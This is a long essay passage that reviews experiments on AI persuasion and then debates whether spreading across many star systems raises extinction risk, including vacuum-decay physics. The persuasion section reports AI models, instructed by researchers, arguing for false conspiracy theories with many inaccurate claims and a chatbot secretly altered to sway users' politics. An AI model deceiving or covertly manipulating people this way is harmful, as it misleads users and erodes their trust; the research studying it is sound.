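Persuasion is the part of this debate with the most experimental evidence. In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The strongest model moved opinion by about 12 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move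 it by 16 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original change.

Knowing about the individual added less than one point. Making many factual-sounding claims helped most, but accuracy fell. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but in the most persuasive combinations nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

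*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 participants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale and how much further AI moved it.

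| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, about 50 words every minute and a half. So present AI seems to persuade the way good human persuaders do, only much faster, rather than by exploiting a new weakness in the mind.

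Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. More worryingly, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults. In the second of their two experiments, a short conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on action was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. For a violent sect, mobilising the few people who already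 half agree with it may matter more than converting others.

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct comparison between persuading people of truths and of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had AI argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale.

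| AI model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without an instruction to be truthful, AI was about as good at spreading these beliefs as at reducing them. When GPT-4o misled participants, they also thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information than when it corrected them, and their trust in AI rose more. This counts against Shulman's hope that people will choose honest advisers once they can tell which ones are honest. People who already trusted AI were easier both to correct and to mislead.

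Other results favour the defence. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favour, and belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds and left its ability to correct them roughly intact. GPT-4o could still mislead people by selecting true facts, however. When a second conversation corrected the false claims GPT-4o had made with its safeguards removed, belief fell to about six points below its starting level.

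In the same research, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, which gives some evidence of how far an idea would spread. After AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After one of the three compliant models argued for it, the proportion rose by only four to nine points, and none of the three increases was statistically clear. People who privately believed a doubtful claim a bit more were still reluctant to repeat it in public, which would keep R down.

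An honest adviser would often have to work before anyone knew the facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first and 1,042 in the second all held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking to an AI reduced their belief by about seven points in both experiments. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on questions and reasons to wait for more information. Two months later, people who had talked to the AI about that attempt were less suspicious of the official story about a second one. But about a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation made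 no clear difference to what people believed about a different shooting.

Simple warnings also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI can be instructed to persuade and may choose its facts selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in their beliefs without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally, but an AI twice as persuasive would cancel out the benefit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. The interface reduced the shift in users' beliefs, but users may also take it as a sign that continuing is safe when they would do better to leave.

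### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all these participants had agreed to a conversation about the topic, and most were being paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life. The researchers built a chatbot and let 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks. They then secretly changed it for some of the voters so that, for eight weeks, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

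Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten users in the secretly persuaded group never saw a mention of it, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the difference. The secret instruction raised the share of people who saw a relevant argument by 51 percentage points, which puts the effect on those people at about 0.07 (0.034 divided by 0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep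 using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. They add that outsiders could detect such manipulation by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. But their chatbot was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained it to persuade. A companion that people talked to for hours every day and consulted about politics and religion would have many more chances to influence them.

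### What would settle the argument

Experiments on today's people and models can establish only a lower limit on how persuasive AI could become. They show that AI can already persuade people better than expert humans can in written conversation, and that false arguments can work about as well as true ones. They did not test whether AI can change people's deepest commitments. Opinions about government policy, or about a conspiracy theory that someone was already unsure of, are probably much easier to change than a religion or a refusal to kill.

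It is also hard to predict how persuasive a superintelligence would be by extrapolating from current models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. If that continued, a thousandfold increase would add only about five points. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage, so computing power is a poor guide. A superintelligence might also use methods that no present model has tried. On the other hand, the researchers note that human psychology might set a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded.

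Repetition could matter more than skill. Suppose each conversation moves a person by a points, and a fraction k of the accumulated change remains by the time of the next one. After many conversations, the total change approaches

a / (1 − k)

If each conversation moved opinion by 10 points and 40% of that shift remained a month later, monthly conversations would hold opinion about 17 points from where it started. If 80% remained, they would hold it 50 points away. Real people would probably respond less each time, and the eight-week field experiment found no clear build-up, though its doses were very small. Nobody has yet reported the effect of a strong persuader talking to the same person every day for a year.

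Dai's side would gain support if an AI limited to human speed still persuaded people better than human experts did, because that would suggest it had found something in the mind that people had not. A change in someone's central values that lasted for years despite correction by a trusted adviser would also support it. A universal memetic hazard would require different evidence, such as one fixed message that had the same large effect on nearly everyone who read it.

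The most useful experiment for Shulman's side would give each participant a personal AI adviser while another AI tried to mislead them. If people ended up closer to the truth, and this continued as both systems became more capable, defence would be keeping up. The evidence would be stronger still if people who were free to choose preferred an honest adviser to a flattering one. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments are a start, but the honest AI in those experiments spoke last and had no opponent.

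Some of the decisive tests would be unethical. No university should try to convert volunteers to a sect that wants to end humanity. For similar reasons, participants in the research on conspiracy theories wrote mock posts instead of publishing real ones. Tests on simulated people might avoid part of the problem, but an accurate enough simulation might be someone who could be harmed.

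## The case that risk grows with the size of a civilisation

A civilisation that cannot stop every plague, war or dangerous ideology might still survive by living in many places. Parfit and Shulman both expected space settlement to make humanity safer. In Nautilus (2018), Phil Torres quotes Elon Musk as saying that life on several planets would "safeguard the existence of humanity" if something catastrophic happened.

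Settling other worlds protects against disasters that stay where they start. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, poisoned air and botched attempts to engineer the climate as dangers that a second planet would escape. Settling many star systems would also protect people from flares, exploding stars and accidents with giant structures in space. JordanStone does not think this is a reason to hurry, because almost none of the planetary disasters would leave Earth less habitable than Mars.

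A few backups can greatly reduce the risk that local disasters will end a civilisation. In a comment on the essay, Toby Ord observed that the number of backups only has to grow logarithmically to give a civilisation some chance of lasting indefinitely. Suppose each planet has an independent 10% chance per century of losing its population, and survivors elsewhere always resettle it before the next century. The chance that all planets lose their populations in the same century is 1% with two planets and 0.01% with four. A civilisation that starts with two planets, and adds two more each time its age in centuries reaches another power of ten, has about a 90% chance of lasting for ever. After 100 million years it would need only 14 planets.

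### Disasters that reach everywhere

JordanStone's essay is mainly about galactic risks, events started in one place that could destroy a civilisation spread over many stars. For example, someone might release machines that copy themselves, travel from star to star and attack every civilisation they find. A new settlement helps a civilisation survive an asteroid strike, but it also adds a place where somebody could build those machines.

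For each of ten such risks, JordanStone, then a doctoral student, guessed the probability that it could happen at all and the probability that it would end a galactic civilisation if it did.

| Galactic risk | Possible? | Would end a galactic civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a more stable state | 50% | 100% |
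| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
| Changes to the fundamental constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| A collision or other contact with another universe | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society, or loss of what makes it worth having | 10% | 100% |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |

He does not rate any of the ten as certain to be both possible and deadly, but he thinks it extremely likely that at least one is. Multiplying the two figures in each row, and treating the rows as independent, puts the chance at 99.6%.

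That total depends heavily on disputed estimates. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that an advanced civilisation could probably defend itself against hostile machines, superintelligences and aliens. He also doubted that societal collapse would spread everywhere from a single starting point. Without those four rows, the chance falls to 71%. The 50% for vacuum decay is JordanStone's reading of an expert survey that Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) later published as *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. Finnveden pointed out that the experts considered it significantly less likely that anyone could cause the decay deliberately. *Destroying the universe* puts that chance at about 25%, and using this figure lowers the total from 71% to 56%. JordanStone also says 1% would be a conservative figure for the speculative physics, and using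 it for the five remaining rows lowers the total to 28%.

By February 2026, JordanStone's estimate of the probability that galactic risks are real and deadly varied from day to day between 20% and 70%. That range seems a fairer summary of the evidence than "extremely likely".

The list may also be incomplete. JordanStone assumes he has named fewer than half of the real dangers, and compares himself to an ancient Roman trying to predict how AI might bring down a modern society. As a rough check, he listed 100 threats to Earth from space and counted how many were discovered in each decade. The rate of discovery seems to have peaked, though superintelligence could raise it again.

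### The arithmetic of many actors

Let p be the chance per century that one star system starts a galactic disaster, and let N be the number of systems. If the systems are independent and p is constant, the chance that at least one of them has started a disaster after t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If p is one in a trillion, a single system has a risk of one in 20 billion over 50 centuries. With 100 billion systems, the risk is about 10% in the first century and over 99% after 50. In Ord's words, such a civilisation would undergo "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century". To keep the total at 1% per century, each system's risk would have to be about one in ten trillion.

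Aligned AI in every system would not remove this problem. Ord says that even if every settlement is well run and none wants to hurt another, part of the accident risk still grows with the number of settlements. He doubts that population has the same effect. A well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen, but if the systems govern themselves, nobody may be able to restrain the most reckless system. Doubling the number of independent governments might therefore double the risk.

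The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so filling it would take hundreds of centuries even at nearly the speed of light. With these odds, somebody would probably start a disaster before settlers reached the far side. The disaster could not travel faster than light either, so it might take hundreds of centuries to reach distant systems.

A civilisation that ends sooner does not necessarily contain less life in total. If p is one in a trillion, the first disaster starts after an average of a trillion system-centuries (one system existing for one century), however fast the civilisation expands. Torres notes that the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so a civilisation that stayed on Earth would have at most about ten million system-centuries. Expansion would therefore give people about 100,000 times as many, even though it would probably end in disaster.

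Ord warns that in the worst case, settling other stars might bring no expected gain. On the same assumptions, that happens when p is about one in ten million per century, because the first disaster then occurs after an average of ten million system-centuries. Below that level, a larger civilisation can have a higher expected value even though it is more likely to destroy itself in any given century.

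### When the systems share a design

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each system's risk is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that every system runs on the same AI, with the same rules, and there is a 1% chance that the design has a flaw that would destroy the whole civilisation within a century. If the design doesn't have that flaw, a hundred billion copies are as safe as one.

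| Arrangement of 100 billion systems | Risk after 1 century | After 50 centuries | After 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent, each with a one-in-a-trillion risk per century | 10% | 99% | practically 100% |
| All identical, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 99% identical, 1% independent | 1.1% | 6% | 64% |

When the systems are identical, each is ten billion times as likely to start a disaster in the first century as an independent system would be, yet the civilisation as a whole is safer. But the arrangement has to cover nearly every system. If one in a hundred is independent, there are still a billion independent systems, and over 1,000 centuries they account for most of the risk.

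JordanStone accepts that if every system ran the same program, the chance of a disaster would be very close to either 0 or 1. OscarD, who also commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested making the systems more alike for this reason, though he worried that this would reduce freedom and the variety of good lives. The table doesn't account for random events, which can turn out differently even in identical systems. If an experiment has a truly random one-in-a-trillion chance of going wrong, running it on identical equipment in 100 billion places still produces about a 10% chance of disaster.

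Systems also share the laws of physics, so a particular disaster may be impossible in all of them, however many chances there are for it to happen. MichaelStJules, a forum member, raised this objection, which is much like Talbot Page's. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone could cause the disaster, the 99% risk after 50 centuries falls to about 50%. Long survival would then be evidence of safety, but JordanStone replied that survivors would still have trouble telling an impossible disaster from a very unlikely one, just as it is hard to tell a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time.

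### The safest number of settlements

Backups reduce the risk from local disasters, while each new settlement adds to the risk of a galactic one. Ord combined the two effects in a simple model. Every planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Local losses are permanent only if every planet fails in the same century. With N planets, the total risk per century is roughly

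0.1^N + N/1,000,000

as long as N is well below a million.

| Planets | Risk to the whole civilisation per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

A civilisation is safest with six planets. A seventh would add slightly more galactic risk than it removed in local risk, and a civilisation of 100 planets is about as safe as one of four.

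Ord calls the model overly simple and its figures arbitrary, but the safest number of planets is small for a wide range of figures. If the galactic risk per planet were a million times lower, at one in a trillion, the safest number would rise only from six to twelve, because each extra planet cuts the local risk tenfold and there is soon almost none left to remove. A civilisation that spreads across the galaxy will therefore be far past its safest size unless its settlements are not independent or most of them cannot start a galactic disaster.

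JordanStone took up this idea in 2026. He thinks the best number depends on how easily settlements can defend themselves, how quickly their values drift apart and which galactic risks are real, so people would have to keep revising it as they learned more. The count should be of independent centres of decision, so a million planets under one reliable set of rules might count as only a few.

In Ord's model, six planets is the safest number but not necessarily the best. Going from six to 100 raises the risk per century from about seven in a million to 100 in a million, while providing nearly 17 times as many places to live. Someone who cares mainly about survival would stop at six, but those extra places might justify a higher risk for someone who cares about the total amount of good life.

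### Torres and Deudney on conflict

Ord's model needs only accidents or a single reckless government. Torres argued in 2018, in the journal *Futures* and then in Nautilus, that ordinary mistrust would also make a scattered humanity more dangerous to itself. People on different planets would grow apart, partly through natural selection but mostly by redesigning their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too. Eventually they might be unable to read each other's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each group would arm to defend itself, and its neighbours would think it was preparing to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

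Within a country, the state limits such fears by keeping a monopoly on force. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called this kind of authority the Leviathan. Torres thinks the distances in space are too great for a Leviathan. Even Gliese 581 d, a planet that is close by galactic standards, is about 20 light years away. A call for help from there would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 years to get there.

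Torres does not expect deterrence to work either. With billions of species in the galaxy, the victims of an attack might not know who attacked them. Some attackers might also not care about punishment. A colony might, for example, want to end all suffering by killing everything able to suffer. JordanStone thinks a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale is the most likely motive for starting a galactic disaster. Torres concludes that settling space could raise the chance of human extinction, and that every delay in doing so is desirable.

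In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), John Danaher separates two claims that Torres might be making: that nobody could rule out a catastrophic interstellar war, and that such a war is likely. He thinks Torres's premises support the first claim much better than the second. Like Rendall, he expects distance to reduce conflict rather than cause it. He also objects to stringing together many barely plausible steps and then calling for great caution because the outcome would be terrible. He suggests that people who reason this way are the most likely to attack first.

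Even if wars were common, they would not threaten the whole civilisation unless they spread. A war between two neighbouring systems could kill billions of people and leave the rest of the galaxy untouched. Torres must therefore also assume that weapons would have a very long reach, or that a chain of alliances and pre-emptive attacks would draw in everyone else.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney's case against settling space does not depend on large numbers of settlements. According to The Space Review, his book *Dark Skies* (2020) derives 12 propositions from geopolitics and concludes that people should not settle space, or should at least wait several centuries. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, picks out four main worries. Weapons in space could make nuclear war on Earth more likely. Building and running large projects in space could push the world towards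 a single authoritarian state. Equipment for deflecting asteroids could be used as a weapon, as Thorstad also warns. A colony on Mars might one day become hostile to Earth.

All four risks could arise with one or two settlements, long before anyone reached another star. They are better examples of danger from new powers than of danger from having many actors. A trustworthy superintelligence might prevent an asteroid attack or a war with Mars, but it could make an authoritarian world state easier to run.

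Milligan, a philosopher, agrees that space brings strategic risks but thinks Deudney is wrong to treat it as a special source of catastrophe. In Milligan's view, using asteroids as weapons is a new version of an old problem, since rockets have always had both peaceful and military uses. Milligan also sees no obviously safer path, because the Earth is already in crisis and every possible future carries serious risk. This is a reasonable objection to giving up on space altogether. It does not address the argument that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of independent actors, though that was not Deudney's main concern.

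### Ćirković's reply

In a reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) argues that Torres wrongly attributes the motives of evolved animals to beings who will no longer be subject to natural selection. He argues that aggression and loyalty to kin come from evolution, and that people who can copy and redesign their own minds need not keep either. Ćirković accepts that conflicting goals and ideologies would remain, but he thinks anyone who expects them to cause constant war has to show why.

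He also doubts that war between stars would make sense. Attackers would have to send forces over enormous distances, while defenders could gather theirs at home and destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of unclaimed stars would offer the same resources without a fight. A movement that wanted converts could broadcast its message with far less effort than it would take to send an army, and Ćirković observes that religions now spread through television preachers rather than crusades. This argument may ease fears of invasion, but it doesn't address the risk that such broadcasts could be used to manipulate people.

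Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković replies that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun into energy. Even then, the destruction would take tens of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare. This is a good argument against a weapon that supplies all the energy itself, but it does not apply to something that grows as it spreads, such as self-replicating machines, because the attacker would have to supply only the first machine.

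Ćirković's most troubling objection is that Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity everywhere, including on Earth. If diversity leads to war, people who redesign themselves on Earth should be even more dangerous than people who do so on distant planets, because their enemies are within easy reach. Ćirković finds this conclusion repugnant because he blames the worst crimes in history on attempts to impose uniformity. The same objection applies to any plan to make all settlements alike, even though such a plan could greatly reduce the risk.

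He is less convincing on galactic accidents. He recommends the "asteroid test", under which a human-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. The traditional figure for extinction by an asteroid is about one in 100 million per year. That may be a sensible limit for one planet, but if 100 billion independent systems each accepted a galactic risk of that size, the first disaster would start after about nine hours on average. The limit therefore has to become much stricter as the number of independent systems grows.

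### From "possible" to "inevitable"

JordanStone writes that if galactic risks exist, the chance that somebody eventually triggers one is effectively 100%. He has since said that the "probably" in his title means just over 50%. Dan_Keys, another forum member, pointed out that this could mean either that slightly more than half of all very large civilisations destroy themselves, or that there is a slightly better than even chance that nearly all of them do. Dan_Keys accepted the first claim and rejected the second, which would weaken hopes for a large future far more.

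An event that always has some chance of happening is not inevitable if that chance falls fast enough. Ord says that risk per system would have to fall as the number of systems rises, and that this would be a huge challenge if people settled billions of systems within a few centuries. The speed of light makes the challenge easier by preventing settlement from growing exponentially for long. At most, the number of systems within reach grows with the cube of time. Suppose it is 10,000 × t³ after t centuries, which is roughly what settlers travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach at first. If p starts at one in a trillion and halves every century, the total risk over all time is less than one in a million. But if p stops falling at any level above zero while the systems remain independent, a disaster eventually becomes nearly certain.

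JordanStone now calls moral convergence one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or descend from similar AI systems, they may all refuse to do anything that could destroy the galaxy, even if they disagree about other things. He says a person's alarm at the argument should depend closely on how much convergence they expect.

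This is an important concession, but convergence has to be extremely thorough. If 99.999% of 100 billion systems agreed, a million would still disagree. Agreement also does little to prevent accidents, and it would be more dangerous than disagreement if everyone wrongly concluded that ending all life was the kindest thing to do.

Several readers thought JordanStone underestimated how much AI could do before large-scale settlement began. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that superintelligence would almost certainly exist before any interstellar civilisation, and would already control the territory where a disaster might start. JordanStone agreed that superintelligence would come first, but said the first mission matters more than the finished civilisation because it could begin an expansion that nobody could stop.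 He conceded that faster ships could probably catch up with early settlers, though the settlers might not accept an AI's rule when the ships arrived. His argument is therefore strongest if people leave before working out how to govern the places they will settle.

Staying on Earth would not remove the danger if other civilisations exist, since they could start a galactic disaster too. Ćirković adds that a humanity confined to Earth would be an easy target for hostile aliens. Joseph_Chu, a forum member, found some reassurance in the age of the universe, because older civilisations have had billions of years to cause such a disaster and we are still here. This is weak evidence, because nobody would see a disaster coming if it travelled at the speed of light, and only people in regions it had not yet reached could make this argument.

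The expansion of the universe limits how far any disaster can spread. Jelle Donders, another reader, pointed out that in 100–150 billion years our small group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others, so nothing that happens elsewhere can reach it. A civilisation that had settled many such groups by then would again have backups that no single event could destroy, but it would first have to survive that long.

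The largest uncertainty is whether any of these disasters could happen. JordanStone assumes that sufficiently advanced technology could cause anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden replied that physicists can describe a black hole with a mass of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. If the laws of physics allow a disaster but no civilisation could ever cause it, it adds no risk however many star systems people settle.

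## Is a weapon without a defence physically possible?

People who agree about how many reckless groups the future will contain can still disagree about whether civilisation will survive them, because they disagree about defence. A defender can stop a missile attack by preventing the launch or by destroying the missile in flight. If each method independently fails 1% of the time, one attempted attack in 10,000 succeeds. If nobody can stop a weapon once it starts, the defender can rely only on prevention, and one attempt in 100 succeeds.

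A watchful civilisation can last if defenders can stop every kind of attack, and Shulman's AI police then have a manageable job. But if even one weapon has no defence and reaches everywhere, a single actor can destroy the whole civilisation, and a civilisation of many independent star systems contains many actors. On Earth, surprise can make a weapon unstoppable for a few years. The long-run risk depends on whether physics allows a weapon that would still be unstoppable after a superintelligence had spent a thousand years looking for a defence.

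### A bubble in empty space

Vacuum decay is the candidate that physicists have studied most. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) explains that, to a physicist, the vacuum is a set of default values for the fields that fill space. One of these, the Higgs field, gives other particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the field's present value to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If you push the boulder a little way uphill, it rolls back. But there may be a deeper valley beyond the hill. If so, that valley is the true vacuum and ours is a false, or metastable, vacuum, which seems stable only because the hill is in the way.

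A false vacuum decays much as a fizzy drink goes flat, according to *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Gas in an opened bottle has to form bubbles to escape, and each bubble needs energy to make its surface. Suppose the wall of a bubble of true vacuum costs an energy σ for each unit of area, and each unit of volume inside releases an energy ε. A bubble of radius R then has the energy

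4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

Doubling a bubble's radius multiplies the energy needed to form its wall by four and the energy released by eight. A bubble with a radius below 2σ/ε therefore shrinks and disappears, while a larger one grows. This formula assumes a thin wall, which is a poor approximation for the Higgs field, but more exact calculations also find a critical size.

Once a bubble passes that size, the energy it releases drives the wall outwards at nearly the speed of light. The flash of radiation from the wall would arrive barely ahead of it, so anyone in the wall's path would have almost no warning. Inside the bubble, particles would have different masses, and chemistry as we know it would be impossible. Calculations from 1980 suggest that the interior would probably collapse under its own gravity.

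A bubble can also appear by chance, but the wait is extremely long. *At Quanta This Week, With a Piece on Vacuum Decay* (2024) gives between 10^411 and 10^1333 years for a cube of space about three billion light years across. Quanta Magazine reports a calculation that the decay may come 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but that would still leave a wait of about 10^407 years at the low end. Any danger would therefore come from somebody causing the decay.

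Vacuum decay would be a strange weapon, because it would kill whoever used it. Somebody might still build it to end suffering, which JordanStone thinks is the most likely motive. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about a survey of physicists, adds that a power might threaten to use it to dominate the others. Researchers might also start the decay by accident, in an experiment whose risk they accepted without their neighbours' agreement.

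### What twenty physicists thought

Stone (the forum writer JordanStone) and colleagues sent that survey to 105 physicists with relevant expertise, and 20 replied. Half of the respondents were professors, and 17 had published on vacuum decay. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay.

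Few respondents gave answers close to either average. On metastability, seven answered between 0% and 10%, six answered 50%, and seven answered between 70% and 95%. Fourteen started from the premise that the Standard Model, the established theory of the known particles, predicts a metastable vacuum, and 13 of those added that the theory is incomplete or unreliable at the high energies involved. Six of the 13 concluded that the prediction is probably wrong, and four concluded that nobody can say whether it is right. The other three gave a high figure anyway because they had no better theory to use.

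Respondents disagreed more sharply about technology. Eleven put the chance of triggering decay at 0%, five put it between 90% and 100%, one said 10% and another said 50%. These answers do not match the published average. Even if the remaining two respondents had both said zero, the average would be at least 25.5%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Multiplying the two published averages gives about a 9% chance that such a weapon is possible, and replacing the published technology average with 25.5% gives about 12%. Neither product is very informative, because most respondents were nearly certain either that the technology could work or that it could not.

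Among those who answered zero, four argued that if anything could trigger the decay, it would have happened already, because the early universe was extremely hot and violent natural events have occurred for almost 14 billion years. Three others thought the required energy too high or the process contrary to quantum theory, and two thought an experiment could act only locally, without affecting the Higgs vacuum. The five at the other end all argued that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. They suggested particle accelerators as large as the Sun, or artificial black holes.

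The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Hardly any respondents came from Asia, and physicists in China could not open the online form. Some people declined to take part because they feared newspapers would use the results to attack existing particle accelerators, and the same worry may have led some respondents to give low answers. Restricting the sample to published physicists who were confident in their answers raises the average for triggering decay to 36.3%. The wording also matters, because someone who thought one attempt in a million would work could fairly answer that technology could not "reliably" trigger decay, even though a civilisation with billions of laboratories would still be in danger.

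### Little energy, in an almost impossible form

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that triggering vacuum decay in the Higgs field would take about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by a metre. JordanStone has assumed that triggering vacuum decay would take at least the energy of a star. The hard part is arranging the energy, which has to take the form of roughly 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the Higgs field, overlapping in a region billions of times smaller than a proton and behaving as a single smooth wave.

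Colliding two particles almost never produces such a state, however energetic they are. The chance falls exponentially with the number of bosons required, so for 1,000 of them it is very roughly e^(−1000), or one in 10^434. Strumia estimates that cosmic rays, which are fast particles produced by stars and black holes, have collided with each other near the necessary energy fewer than about 10^70 times in the history of the visible universe. That is far too few to expect even one collision to have produced such a state.

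Heat does not help either. A violent collision of many particles makes a fireball, but most of the particles in it get heavier when the Higgs field gets stronger. Strengthening the field inside a fireball therefore takes extra energy, which keeps the field near its present value.

These results weaken the argument that decay would have happened already. A great many two-particle collisions have occurred in nature, which is good evidence that the next few generations of particle accelerators are safe. But 1,000 particles have never come together naturally at one point with that much energy, so the natural record is no evidence about a machine built to make that happen. The opposite argument is no stronger because, as Finnveden noted, physics may permit a state without permitting any way to reach it.

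Strumia's idea for making the wave directly is to collide muons (heavy relatives of the electron) with their antiparticles, so that each collision makes one Higgs boson flying towards a common centre. *Destroying the universe* calculates that, at present rates of acceleration, each accelerator would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Strumia's formula implies that when a muon meets an antimuon, they make a suitable boson at best about once in 100 million times, so 1,000 bosons would take around 100 billion meetings. The bosons would also have to form within about 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre of the centre, or they would decay before reaching it.

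Even then, the bosons would be separate particles rather than one wave, and the failed collisions would fill the centre with hot debris. To avoid this, the muons would have to arrive as a perfectly matched wave spread over a whole sphere. The essay calls preparing even one such pair "completely fantastical", and the scheme would need an enormous number of pairs at once.

In a 2026 update, Strumia describes another possibility that the essay does not discuss. Four or more intense beams of electrons, all spinning the same way relative to their motion, would meet at a point and create a very strong field there. The field would pull Higgs particles out of the vacuum, and each trapped particle would make the next more likely, as in a laser. In Strumia's simulations, the beams started a bubble at a strength of 100 on the paper's scale, but not at 90. The beams would carry about 160 million joules,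 roughly the energy in five litres of petrol, but each electron would need several million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. The simulations leave out some heating and scattering, and Strumia says only a full calculation can show whether the method works. Until someone does that calculation, the essay's estimate for this kind of engineering looks a little low.

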